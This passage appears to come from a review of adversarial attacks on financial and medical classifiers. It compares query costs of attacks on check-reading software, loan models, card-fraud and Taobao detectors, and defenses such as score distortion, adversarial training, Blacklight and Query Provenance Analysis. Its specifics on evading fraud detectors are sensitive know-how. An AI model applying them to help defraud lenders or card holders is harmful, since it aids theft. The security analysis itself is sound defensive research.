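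### What a query is in lending and payments

To query a live lending model, an attacker has to submit a loan application. The lender usually records it under the applicant's name and may check a credit file or ask for documents before deciding. At one application a day, 300 queries would take about ten months.

Some changes also take work before the attacker can submit them. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) estimates the cost of different changes to a credit application, separating a new phone number from changes that need a forged document or a permanent change in the applicant's status. It also covers credit scores from outside agencies, which an applicant can raise by "piggybacking" on the account of someone with a good credit history. The study assumes that piggybacking moves the score halfway to the maximum, so 0.5 on a scale from 0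 to 1 becomes 0.75. An attack program can test 0.75 in one query, but an applicant has to arrange the piggybacking and wait for the score to change.

A lender that tests its own model can make as many queries as its computing budget allows. *PermuteAttack* (Hashemi and Fathi, 2020), by researchers at Borealis AI and Royal Bank of Canada, proposes using attacks to check and explain credit-scoring models.

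In card fraud, a query is an attempted payment with a stolen card. Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) point out in *FRAUD-RLA* that a thief has no separate practice phase, because every test payment is also a fraud. A successful payment already gains the thief something, and a failed one may get the card blocked. Someone attacking an image classifier may accept 1,000 failed queries for one success, but a thief with a limited supply of cards needs payments to succeed from the start.

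Lunghi and colleagues argue that earlier attacks require access that card thieves rarely have. Boundary Attack and similar methods send many queries around one starting point and require knowledge of every input feature, including totals from the card's and shop's past payments, which a thief normally can't see. Surrogate attacks need labeled fraud data, which is hard to get. Earlier attacks on BankSealer, a fraud detection system, relied on malware on the victim's device to read past transactions. Infecting a device is much harder than stealing a card number, and harder to repeat on a large scale.

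They also argue that a thief doesn't need to keep changes small, because investigators see only the most suspicious payments. If so, a perturbation budget matters much less for card payments than for images or loan applications that staff read.

### Check-reading software with two readers

For *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems* (2020), Balkanski, Chase and colleagues licensed software from companies that supply check-processing systems to most major US banks. The software reads the amount on a check twice, once from the digits and once from the words. It flags the check if the readings disagree or its confidence in them is low.

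The software works on black-and-white images, so an attack can't hide its changes as slight shifts in brightness. The researchers' method, SCAR, flips pixels between black and white. It measures how much each flip lowers the score for the correct reading, keeps the best flip and repeats. It flips only pixels on the edges of the writing, where changes are harder to notice. To save queries, it first tries pixels that helped in the previous round and the neighbors of the last pixel it flipped.

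To make both readers give the same wrong amount, the attack has three stages:

1. Attack each reader separately to lower its confidence in the correct amount.
2. Choose a wrong amount that both readers now consider fairly likely.
3. Attack each reader again to raise its score for that amount.

In the second stage, the attack takes the lower of the two readers' scores for each wrong amount and picks the amount whose lower score is highest. Suppose the digit reader gives $901 a score of 0.40 and $701 a score of 0.30, while the word reader gives them 0.05 and 0.20. The attack picks $701 because its lower score is 0.20, while that of $901 is 0.05.

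The attack succeeded on 19 of 111 checks. In one case, both readers read a $401 check as $701 with at least 80% confidence. About three-quarters of the 19 were high-confidence successes, in which both readers gave the wrong amount a score of at least 50%. The table gives averages for these.

| Reader | Mean queries | Mean pixels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,615 | 11.8 |
| Words | 8,757 | 14.9 |
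| Both | 10,372 | 26.6 |

The averages exclude the 92 failures. If each failure took as many queries as a high-confidence success, the attack would have used about 60,000 queries per success. But if the software reads both amounts from every image, an attacker could test changes to the digits and the words in one submission. The number of submissions per check would then be closer to 8,757 than to 10,372.

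The second reader makes the attack harder partly because the attacker has to run a second search, which in this case took more than five times as many queries as the first. The attack also has to be targeted, since two different wrong amounts would get the check flagged. The software returns scores only for the amounts it ranks as most likely, and the two readers' lists may share only the correct amount, which leaves the attacker with no shared wrong amount to target.

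The attack also succeeds less often because it must fool both readers. If each reader independently gave the chosen wrong amount on 41% of checks, both would do so on 17%. Against research models that read single handwritten digits and letters, SCAR succeeded on nearly every image. But we can't attribute the whole difference to the second reader, because the commercial software also had a harder task and may have been better at it.

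The attack depended on the software's confidence scores. A bank's app need not show these scores to customers, and an attacker who queried the model through the app would have to deposit the same check thousands of times, while one who had the software could search offline and deposit the check once. Balkanski and colleagues note that access to such software is limited and that each query is expensive.

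### From 100% on a loan model to 13.6% in production

Cartella and colleagues report that three attacks on a research model trained on German loan applications each succeeded on all 82 applications. They report a much lower success rate on a live product.

The same attacks had at first failed on every application because the attack software used the wrong cut-off. The model declined applications with a risk score above 0.192, but the software counted any score below 0.5 as a success. It would have stopped at a score of 0.275, for example, although the lender would still decline the application. With the correct cut-off, all three attacks had a 100% success rate, which did not change when the researchers allowed only valid values in fields that an applicant can edit.

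For the production test, Cartella and colleagues used a different financial task, which they don't disclose for security reasons. They altered 44 fraudulent transactions using a surrogate and submitted them to the real system. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals, but accepted only six automatically. With so few transactions, the true rate of automatic acceptance could be from about 6% to 27%.

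Feedback probably explains much of the gap. On the loan model, the attacks could check each change against the target and continue until the model approved the application. In production, the transactions had to work without being adjusted in this way. Changes found using the surrogate usually lowered the real system's score, but 29 of the 35 reductions were too small. Cartella and colleagues suggest aiming for a lower score on the surrogate, which would leave more room for error.

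The two tests also used different data and models, so feedback may not be the only cause. The 13.6% could be too high for an outsider, because the study assumes the attacker has the training data. An outsider who could send repeated queries might do better, but the study gives no query counts for either test.

### Taobao's fraud detector

Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site, uses a neural network to find fake purchases that sellers arrange to make their products look popular. Guo, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform*, tested attacks on this detector offline. They trained the detector on three million real transactions and tested it on 300,000 later ones.

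The attacks changed counts of the buyer's recent activity, such as how many items in each product category the buyer had added to a cart or marked as a favorite. They could only increase these counts, and only by whole numbers. An automated script could make these changes by visiting extra items before the fake purchase, and Taobao's experts judged a sample of the changes to be feasible.

The study measures average precision, which summarizes how well a detector separates fraud from genuine purchases across all possible cut-offs. Average precision was 0.892 without an attack and fell to 0.205 under the strongest attack, R3, which needed white-box access because it used the network's gradients. Another attack, AIS, used only the fraud score and reduced average precision to 0.207. An attacker therefore needs to see the score, but doesn't need white-box access, to cause a drop this large.

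The table shows results for attacks with a limit on the total number of added interactions. The success rates are for AIS at one fixed cut-off and cover frauds that the detector caught before the attack.

| Added interactions | Average precision, R3 | Average precision, AIS | Success, buyers with no recent activity | Success, other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.745 | 0.726 | 19.3% | 28.7% |
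| 20 | 0.463 | 0.434 | 84.9% | 54.1% |
| 30 | 0.251 | 0.238 | 97.8% | 66.4% |

About two-thirds of fraudulent purchases came from buyers with no recent activity. Experts at Taobao think simple scripts made most of these purchases. The other fraudulent buyers averaged 377 interactions, so 20 more is an increase of only about 5%.

Guo and colleagues don't report query counts. AIS took between 40 and 129 seconds per transaction, depending on the limit, but that was with direct access to the model. At each step, AIS tests the effect of one extra interaction in every product category. With a hypothetical 500 categories, adding 20 interactions would take at least 10,000 queries. A seller attacking the live site would need to make a purchase for each query, and Taobao has no obvious reason to show sellers the fraud score.

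Guo and colleagues retrained the original model on altered transactions, after which its average precision stayed at 0.859 or above under every attack they tried. Taobao adopted this training process in November 2018, so the original model's results don't describe the live detector used since then.

### Credit-scoring models

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020), in *Search-based adversarial testing and improvement of constrained credit scoring systems*, attacked a real-world credit-scoring system. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review, describes their method as a genetic search with four aims: to change the decision, keep changes to the record small, obey the rules for a valid record and increase the overdraft the customer gets.

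A genetic search starts with many altered versions of an application, keeps the best, and combines and changes them to produce the next round. Each new version needs a query, so 100 versions per round for 100 rounds would take about 10,000 queries per application. The overdraft aim is unusual because most attacks count any approval as a success, even though a fraudster would much rather get a large overdraft than a small one. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) kept the other three aims in a later, more general version of the method, which they tested on Lending Club loans.

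In *Boundary on the Table*, Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) report that their attack succeeded on 95.7% to 100% of applications in a public credit card data set, across eight research models. They also list results from a 2021 study on the same data, in which black-box attacks succeeded on 32% to 86%, depending on the model. Each study trained its own models, so the difference in attacks may not explain all of the improvement.

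Kazoom and colleagues describe their attack as needing few queries, but they count iterations, up to a maximum of 10, and each iteration can include several queries. The attack first makes increasingly large changes until the decision flips, then uses binary search to find the boundary, and finally moves one field at a time back toward its original value. By their formula, this last stage can take up to K × d queries, where K is the maximum number of updates per field and d is the number of fields, so 20 fields with up to five updates each could take 100 queries.

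The attack also ran to its limit of 10 iterations on seven of the eight models. The exception was a language model that the researchers had not trained for the task, and it was right only 53% of the time. So the iteration counts don't show that credit decisions are quick to attack. In the same study, the attack needed fewer than 10 iterations on simpler data, such as tic-tac-toe results.

The attack is meant to use only the model's decisions, but it selects which fields to change using SHAP values, which measure each field's influence. Estimating SHAP values for an unknown model takes extra queries or a surrogate model, and the iteration counts don't include this work.

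*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* includes a "black-box" test that sets a share of the fields to extreme values. Like the noise tests on skin images, this test involves no search, so there is no search speed to compare.

### Query counts for other kinds of records

The credit studies give few query counts, so the best available figures for tabular records come from outside finance. Itzhakev and colleagues attacked four models on each of three data sets: Twitter accounts, intensive-care patients and video transmissions. The records had 23 to 115 fields, so they are closer in size to a loan application than to a photograph. The table gives the range of mean query counts across the four models.

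| Records | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | 275–310 | about 120,000 |
| Intensive-care patients | 902–3,532 | 119,231–121,633 |
| Video transmissions | 57,628–60,173 | 16,311–118,374 |

Both attacks succeeded on at least 97.9% of the Twitter and intensive-care records, but on only 50% to 83% of the video records. Boundary Attack needed roughly 200 times as many queries on the video data as on the Twitter data, although the video records had far fewer fields. The number of fields alone is therefore a poor predictor of the number of queries.

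These counts are also much higher than the number of queries needed for a first success, because both methods use most of their queries to shrink the change. A loan applicant willing to make a large change could stop much earlier.

Transfer attacks on the same data needed one query per record. On the Twitter accounts, between 3% and 86% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the target model and on how the attack chose which fields to change. The attacker's surrogate model had as much training data as the target, from the same source, and few outsiders could get equivalent data in lending.

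### Transfer attacks on card-fraud models

*Foe for Fraud* (Fok, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that 34 of the 36 altered card payments that fooled one fraud model (94%) also fooled a second. The researchers used a public set of 284,807 European card transactions from 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. They altered the payments with a white-box attack on a logistic regression model, which reduced the share of frauds that model caught from 92% to 56%. The second model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

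The 94% figure covers only payments that had already fooled the first model. The test set contained about 98 frauds, of which the first model originally caught about 90. An attacker starting with those 90 would have got 34 past the random forest, or 38%. The two models were also trained on the same data, which usually makes transfer easier.

The changes were large, and a thief couldn't have made most of them. The attack moved every feature up or down by 2.2. This made little difference to the payment amount, which fell from 19.73 to 17.53 in one example. But 28 of the 30 features are mathematical mixtures of the original data, created by the publishers to protect confidentiality. One of these went from −0.15 to −2.35. Nobody can set such a feature directly, and we can't tell whether any real payment would produce all the new values together.

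*Black-Box Attack-Based Security Evaluation Framework for Credit Card Fraud Detection Models* also uses transfer attacks, on two real data sets. Six models trained on labeled frauds lost most of their ability to detect fraud, while two trained without labels were less affected. The abstract gives no success rates.

### Learning from blocked payments

Lunghi and colleagues designed FRAUD-RLA, the only attack here that counts every query as a fraud. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. For each payment, the program chooses the values a thief controls, such as the amount, and gets a reward of 1 if the payment goes through and 0 if the detector blocks it. It then adjusts its choices for the next payment. It starts with no transaction data and never sees the detector's scores.

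The researchers compared it with mimicry, which copies the statistics of at least 1,000 genuine transactions. Each detector combined a machine-learning model with a rule that blocked extreme values. The table gives the share of simulated payments that got through, counting from the first payment. In the "payment only" rows, the attacker neither controls nor sees the features based on past activity.

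| Model | Attacker controls | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | All features | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest | Payment only | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network | All features | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network | Payment only | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

In the first row, the detector blocked about 630 of the first 1,000 payments as the attacker learned to evade it. About 88% of the next 3,000 got through, but a thief would need a very large supply of cards to reach that stage.

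The "payment only" rows are more realistic, and in them the choice of model matters far more than the number of queries. Both models were 89% accurate on ordinary data, but the neural network let through 80% of the first 300 payments and the random forest let through 24%. The random forest had missed 18% of ordinary frauds before any attack, so the attack gained little against it.

Random forests didn't always resist attacks so well. FRAUD-RLA got 48% of the first 300 payments and 69% of the first 4,000 past a random forest on the card data that Fok and colleagues also used, with half the features fixed and another quarter hidden. The researchers had to choose the fixed and hidden features at random because the mixtures have no clear meaning, so this test is a weaker guide to what a thief could control.

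These success rates may not hold at a bank. Lunghi and colleagues balanced their data so that half the transactions were frauds, whereas the real share in the European card data is 0.17%. A bank has to choose a cut-off that avoids blocking huge numbers of genuine payments. The researchers also acknowledge that a pattern may stop working after a bank updates its detector.

### The financial studies compared

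The table covers the main tests on financial data described above. "Not stated" means that the study doesn't give the figure.

| Study | Target | Access | Size of change | Query budget | Result | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balkanski and colleagues | Licensed check-reading software | Scores for the likeliest amounts | About 12 and 15 pixels in high-confidence successes | Not stated; mean of 10,372 used in those successes | 17.1% success | 111 checks |
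| Cartella and colleagues | One research model, loans | Scores or label, depending on the attack | No limit stated | Not stated | 100% success | 82 applications |
| Cartella and colleagues | Production fraud detector | Transfer | Not stated | None before the final transaction | 13.6% success | 44 transactions |
| Guo and colleagues | Taobao's detector, offline | Fraud score (AIS) | Up to 30 added interactions | Not stated | Average precision down from 0.892 to 0.238 | 300,000 transactions |
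| Kazoom and colleagues | Eight research models, credit cards | Label, plus SHAP values | Not stated | 10 iterations, each with one or more queries | 95.7–100% success | Not stated |
| Fok and colleagues | One research model, card fraud | Transfer | 2.2 on every feature | None before the final payment | 94% of examples that fooled the surrogate | 36 payments |
| Lunghi and colleagues | Two research models, simulated card fraud | Label only | No limit, but a rule blocks extreme values | 300 to 4,000 payments in total | 15–97% of payments accepted | Up to 4,000 payments per test |

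## What makes an attack need more queries

A defender can slow an attack by returning less informative answers, training a model that is harder to fool, watching for suspicious queries or limiting how many queries each person can send. These measures generally work better against an attack that needs thousands of queries than against one that needs 20. Most of them also have some downside for honest users.

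### Hiding the scores

The simplest defense is to return only the label, which prevents score-based attacks but still allows label-only attacks.

On research models, the best label-only attacks now need a few times as many queries as score-based ones. The score-based Square Attack and the label-only DPAttack both succeeded on every image on ResNet-50. Square Attack needed a median of 11 queries and a mean of 73, while DPAttack needed a median of 39 and a mean of 180. Hiding the scores might therefore multiply the number of queries by two to four, although the two tests used different images and perhaps different versions of the model. The gap would be much wider for an attacker limited to an older label-only method such as HopSkipJump.

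Liu and colleagues write that some medical-imaging systems and phone software do not return scores. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) find that image-recognition services often return scores for the top few labels.

The harm from hiding scores depends on who needs them. A radiologist who sees only "pneumonia" can't tell a 51% result from a 99% one, so can't use the score to decide which scans to check first. A lender loses little by telling an applicant only "approve" or "decline".

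### Distorting the scores

A service can also return scores that mislead an attacker. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) describes a defense that randomly changes the scores but keeps the label, and reports that the defense isn't effective against label-only attacks. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* proposes shaping the scores so that the gradient an attacker estimates from them points the wrong way.

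Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, published in February, alter the margin, which is the gap between the model's two highest scores. A score-based attack tries to reduce this gap to zero, where the label changes. The defense divides the possible margins into intervals of width τ. If L is the true margin and b is the start of its interval, the service reports one of two values:

high = b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)

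low = b + hτ − h(L − b)

Here h is a constant between 0 and 1. Each interval consists of narrow bands that alternate between the two formulas. As the true margin shrinks, the reported margin shrinks in a "high" band, as an attacker would expect, but grows in a "low" band. The attacker can't see which formula the service has used.

Fu and colleagues set τ to 6 and h to 0.3 in their tests. The margins are raw scores, like z in the loan example. The table shows what an attacker would see as an image gets closer to a new label.

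| True margin | Formula | Reported margin | Does the attacker keep the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 | High | 5.37 | Starting point |
| 4.6 | High | 5.02 | Yes |
| 4.0 | Low | 0.60 | Yes |
| 3.5 | Low | 0.75 | No |
| 3.0 | High | 3.90 | No |
| 2.0 | High | 3.20 | No |

After the third row, every further improvement within the interval looks like a change for the worse, so an ordinary attack gets stuck at a true margin of 4.0.

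Fu and colleagues tested the defense with Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet images per model, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 2,500 queries. They also tried versions of the attack they had adapted to score-altering defenses. The table gives success rates calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Model | No defense, standard attack | Defense, standard attack | Defense, best adapted attack |
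|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 98.4% | 27.7% | 39.1% |
| RegNet-Y | 96.9% | 23.6% | 33.7% |
| MaxViT-T | 84.9% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

The adapted attack that worked best against the defense succeeded on 41.9% of images on the undefended WideResNet-50, only slightly more than with the defense in place. The defense therefore helps mainly by forcing the attacker to use a weaker attack. These tests don't show how many queries would restore the original success rate.

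One version of AAA, an earlier score-altering defense, held Square Attack to a 26.6% success rate on WideResNet-50, but an adapted attack reached 77.8%. A defense's results against standard attacks can therefore overstate how well it protects a model.

Fu and colleagues also prove a limit for a randomized version of their defense. Even with unlimited queries, a standard attack succeeds with a probability of at most

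p^k, where k is (τ − ε)/ε, rounded down

Here p is the chance that the service uses the "high" formula, and ε is the most that one step of the attack can move the margin. The proof assumes that the true margin starts at τ or higher. With p at 0.5, τ at 6 and ε at 0.5, the limit is about 1 in 2,000. Raising ε to 2 raises the limit to 1 in 4. Square Attack's early steps change large blocks of pixels, which may be one reason it still succeeded on more than a quarter of the images on WideResNet-50.

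The defense never changes the label that honest users get, but it can make the score badly wrong. In a two-label model, a true margin of 4.0 means 98% confidence, while a reported margin of 0.6 means 65%. A hospital that reviews every result below 90% would review this one unnecessarily. The defense does nothing against label-only attacks.

Adding random noise to each input before classification avoids this kind of systematic distortion but can change the label. In the same tests on WideResNet-50, two levels of noise cut the standard attack's success rate to 53.6% and 46.7%. They also made the model misclassify 2.6% and 4.2% of unaltered images that it had classified correctly without noise.

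### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered inputs. They repeat the attacks as the model changes, so that it learns to resist the alterations that currently fool it. Unlike hiding or distorting scores, this can also protect against label-only and transfer attacks.

Liu and colleagues ran label-only attacks on models hardened by adversarial training. The hardened models were versions of WideResNet, while the ordinary ImageNet model was ResNet-50, so architecture may explain part of the difference. The table gives success rates with a budget of 1,000 queries.

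| Attack | Ordinary ImageNet model | Hardened ImageNet model | Hardened CIFAR-10 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 20.5% | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| RayS | 89.5% | 44.5% | 20.5% |
| ADBA | 93.5% | 45.0% | 20.0% |
| DPAttack, self-tuning | 97.5% | 48.5% | 21.0% |

If each failure counts as 1,000 queries, DPAttack used about 1,250 queries per success on the hardened ImageNet model, eight times as many as on the ordinary one. On the hardened CIFAR-10 model, it used nearly 4,000 and beat RayS by one image out of 200, so a better search method made almost no difference there.

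When DPAttack succeeded on the hardened ImageNet model, it was still quick, with a median of 90 queries compared with 36 on the ordinary model. But it failed on about half the images even after the full 1,000 queries. For some of those images, there may be no change within the perturbation budget that fools the model, in which case more queries wouldn't help.

Fu and colleagues write that adversarial training takes a lot of computing, lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and often works poorly against kinds of attack that the developers didn't train on. If a diagnostic model became one percentage point less accurate, it would make 1,000 more errors in every 100,000 scans, even if nobody attacked it. The loss of accuracy may be acceptable in fraud detection, since Taobao adopted this kind of training for its own detector.

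### Blacklight compares fingerprints

Query-based attacks usually send many slightly different versions of one input. Stateful detection stores past queries and looks for this pattern. Comparing every new image with every old one would be slow, so Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, reduce each image to a short fingerprint:

1. Round the pixel values to a few coarse levels, so that tiny changes often disappear.
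2. Put the values in a single line and slide a window along it, one value at a time.
3. Convert the contents of each window into a number with a one-way hash function, which also uses a secret random value.
4. Keep the 50 highest numbers as the fingerprint.
5. Flag the image if more than 25 of its numbers match those of any stored fingerprint.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which form 3,053 overlapping windows of 20 values each. Changing one value affects at most 20 windows, so on average fewer than one of the 50 numbers in the fingerprint would change. Two unrelated photographs would share few or none of these numbers.

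The table shows results for targeted attacks, each on 50 ImageNet images. The second column gives the median number of queries each attack needed to succeed without the defense.

| Attack | Median queries to succeed | Average queries before detection | Share of queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsimonious Attack | 3,066 | 2 | 99.9% |
| NES, using scores | 10,213 | 3 | 97.6% |
| HopSkipJump | 12,625 | 7 | 98.3% |
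| Boundary Attack | 69,509 | 48 | 94.9% |

When Blacklight rejected every flagged query, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. Liu and colleagues later found that Blacklight also flagged RayS after about five queries and ADBA after two.

False alarms affected fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. Li, Shan and colleagues prefer rejecting the query to closing the account, because a rejection does little harm to an honest user and an attacker can open another account. Storing a million fingerprints takes only about two gigabytes.

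The defender still has to clear the stored fingerprints periodically. If they are cleared every 24 hours, an attacker who stops at each rejection and waits for the next clearing would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack tested on CIFAR-10.

### Query Provenance Analysis looks at the whole sequence

Legitimate queries can also resemble each other, so comparing queries in pairs can't show whether they belong to an attack. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links each new query to the most similar earlier one, unless the similarity is very low. An attack builds a large cluster of linked queries, while most legitimate queries stay alone or in small groups.

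The system adds up the similarities of all the links in a cluster. Two legitimate photographs joined by one link with a similarity of 0.6 get a total of 0.6, while 20 attack queries joined by 19 such links get 11.4. A statistical test picks out clusters with unusually high totals, and a small neural network then uses their structure to classify them as likely attacks or not.

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested six attacks on four sets of images, with attack queries making up 1% of the total. These are the averages:

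| Measure | Blacklight | Query Provenance Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Attack queries flagged | 71% | 96% |
| Flagged queries that were attacks | 77% | 98% |
| Honest queries flagged | 0.77% | 0.04% |
| Queries before detection | 5 | 20 |

Blacklight's average false-alarm rate is high mainly because the rate reached 13% for one combination of attack and data set. The rate was at most 0.14% for every other combination.

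Some later attacks evade Blacklight and similar detectors. In tests, such attacks had an average success rate of 78% against Blacklight and 4% against Query Provenance Analysis.

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.04% can be a problem if attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million queries, of which 100 come from an attack. At the rates in the table, Query Provenance Analysis would flag 96 attack queries and about 400 legitimate ones, so about four out of five flagged queries would be legitimate.

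Legitimate queries that are nearly identical cause many more false alarms. When Li, Zhang and colleagues submitted the frames of ordinary videos as queries, Blacklight flagged 31.68% of them and Query Provenance Analysis flagged 0.23%. Neighboring slices of a CT scan might cause a similar problem. A borrower who tries several loan amounts in an online form might too, although both systems were designed for images.

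*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) reduces false alarms by also checking how the confidence scores change over time. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the scores in an attack tend to depend on those before them. The paper reports a false-alarm rate of at most 6%, compared with 42% for another detector.

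Query Provenance Analysis reacts more slowly than Blacklight because it can assess queries only after they form a cluster. Li, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks finishing within ten queries are hard to detect. They also estimate that an attacker who sent only 20 queries between daily resets would need 333 days, based on an average of 6,721 queries per attack. By the same calculation, an attack that needs 20 queries would take one day.

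### Transfer attacks leave little to detect

When a transfer attack sends the target only the finished input, a defense has no sequence of similar queries to detect. Li, Shan and colleagues state that Blacklight can't defend against these attacks. Limiting queries doesn't help either, because the attacker needs only one.

A defender can still make the finished input less likely to work. Li, Shan and colleagues combined Blacklight with adversarial training on three network types. A surrogate attack from 2016 then had no success on CIFAR-10, but they didn't test today's much stronger transfer attacks.

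Ordinary image compression can also weaken a finished adversarial image. Panebianco and colleagues used score-based attacks to make a model label cats as dogs, then saved the altered images as JPEGs. Only 2.0% of SimBA's images and 15.3% of Square Attack's kept nearly all of their effect, compared with 18.7% for the team's own attack, which makes smoother changes. These attacks did not account for compression while searching, so compression could protect less if the attacker's queries were compressed too.

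### Rate limits and identity checks

The table compares how several hypothetical limits affect two attacks. We assume that the attacker has one account unless stated otherwise, and that the system flags half of the queries as bad.

| Measure | Attack with 20 queries | Attack with 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 queries per account per day | Finishes the same day | Takes 100 days |
| One loan application per day | Takes 20 days | Takes 27 years |
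| A fee of $1.50 per 1,000 queries | Costs 3 cents | Costs $15 |
| Account closed after ten flagged queries | Uses up one account | Uses up 500 accounts |
| Detector that reacts after 20 similar queries | Reacts at the last query | Reacts after 0.2% of the attack |

The shorter attack would take only four days even at five queries a day, so a daily limit would have to be very low to hinder it. The limit also has to be high enough for the busiest honest user. A radiology department may submit hundreds of scans a day, and a limit that allows this would barely slow an attacker. A lender can restrict each applicant to a few applications a month with much less inconvenience.

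Rate limits are weak if accounts are free. With 50 accounts, the 100-day attack takes two days. Identity checks make extra accounts harder to get. If each account cost an attacker $50, the 500 accounts in the table would cost $25,000, while the shorter attack would still need only one account. The checks also add paperwork and delay for honest users, and some people without the right documents may lose access.

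### A second independent model

A system can also require two models to agree before it accepts an input, as the check-reading software does. If the attacker has to search separately for a change that fools each model, and both searches need the same number of queries, a 20-query attack grows to 40 queries, which hardly matters, and a 10,000-query attack grows to 20,000.

The effect on the success rate can be greater. If the results are independent, an attack that fools each model 41% of the time fools both 17% of the time, while one that fools each model 95% of the time fools both 90% of the time. Models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, so a change that fools one may fool the other without a second search.

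Two models that make different mistakes offer better protection, but they also turn away more honest people. Suppose a lender approves only applicants whom two loan models both accept, and each model wrongly declines 5% of good applicants. If the models' errors are independent, the lender declines 9.75% of good applicants. If their errors are identical, the lender declines only 5%, but the second model adds no protection.

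## Are diagnosis and credit scoring especially exposed?

Researchers often treat medical and financial models as unusually attractive or easy targets. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) argues that medicine may be "uniquely susceptible" for both financial and technical reasons. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* (Radanliev, Santos and Maple, 2026) includes medical imaging and credit scoring among the systems where errors could do serious harm.

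The argument needs five premises:

1. Someone gains from a wrong prediction.
2. That person can query the model or a close copy of it.
3. A small, valid change to the input is enough.
4. Nobody notices before the harm is done.
5. The attack is easier than ordinary fraud or tampering.

All five conditions have to hold for the same person. A patient who can query a skin cancer app has no reason to fool it, and a dishonest doctor who could profit from a false diagnosis may have no way to query the insurer's model.

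### Who gains from a wrong prediction

Finlayson and colleagues base their case on how doctors and hospitals are paid in the US. The country spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and they cite an estimate of up to $272 billion in medical fraud in 2011. Doctors and hospitals receive more for some diagnoses than for others, and some of them "upcode", choosing the billing codes that pay the most. Finlayson and colleagues expected insurers to respond by requiring a model to confirm certain diagnoses before paying. A doctor could then profit by altering an image so that the model confirmed a disease the patient didn't have.

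Others could also gain from these attacks. A company testing a cancer drug could alter scans so that a model measured the tumors as smaller than they were. An insurer could alter mildly abnormal retinal photographs to avoid paying for eye surgery.

The fraud figures show that people cheat the healthcare system, but not that they would gain by fooling a classifier. Finlayson and colleagues call their cases hypothetical, and in each one a payment or an approval depends directly on a model's output. If the model only advises a radiologist, there may be nothing to gain from changing its output. But even one insurer that paid automatically based on a model's output would create an incentive. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it had approved an algorithm that makes a diagnosis without a clinician.

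*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* suggests that drug companies and healthcare providers might manipulate medical chatbots to serve their own interests. The paper's attacks tamper with a model's instructions or training, so it offers evidence about possible motives but not about the effect of small changes to a scan.

The motive is much clearer in lending and payments. A fraudster whose loan application succeeds gets the money, and a thief whose card payment goes through gets the goods.

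### Who can query the model

Anyone can download a consumer app and photograph the same mole repeatedly. A hospital's model usually receives images from the hospital's own scanners and returns results to staff, so an outsider would first have to break into the network.

But the people with the clearest motive are often insiders. A radiology practice that licensed the same software as an insurer could query it offline, as Balkanski and colleagues did with the check readers. If the insurer ran a private model, the practice would have to submit a claim for payment in a patient's name for each query.

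A doctor in that position could use a surrogate instead. Finlayson and colleagues point out that most successful medical image models start from one of a few standard networks trained on ImageNet, which makes a close surrogate easier to build. They tested this with research models based on ResNet-50, changing each pixel value by at most 0.02. Noise computed on a separately trained ResNet-50 cut the target's accuracy from 91.0% to 0.01% on retinal photographs, from 94.9% to 15.1% on chest X-rays and from 87.6% to 37.9% on skin images.

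These conditions favored the attacker because the surrogate had the same architecture as the target. Bortsova and colleagues' tests show how much weaker an attack can become when the two architectures differ. Finlayson and colleagues argue, however, that developers will probably publish their architectures because medical products must undergo review.

This premise is weak for lending and payments, because each query is a real application or an attempted theft. A loan broker could submit applications for hundreds of clients without looking suspicious and use the decisions to train a surrogate model. But because each application would describe a different person, the broker couldn't use them to test small changes to one record.

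### Whether a small change is enough

*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) provides some evidence that medical images are easier to attack than everyday photographs. It attributes this partly to the complex textures of some medical images, which create many areas where a small change has a large effect. The more important reason it gives is that networks designed for huge collections of photographs can be more complex than a medical task needs, which can make their outputs change sharply in response to small alterations.

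*The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) links robustness to the training data instead. It measures "label sharpness", or how abruptly the correct label changes between similar images. Two chest X-rays that differ only by a small shadow may need different labels, whereas a photograph of a cat rarely looks much like one of a truck. Medical data sets typically had sharper labels than data sets of everyday images, and models trained on sharper labels were less robust.

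Neither finding measures how many queries an attack needs, and a tiny change that fools a model can still take many queries to find. With the same L∞ limit, RayS needed roughly as many queries to attack breast ultrasound scans as ImageNet photographs.

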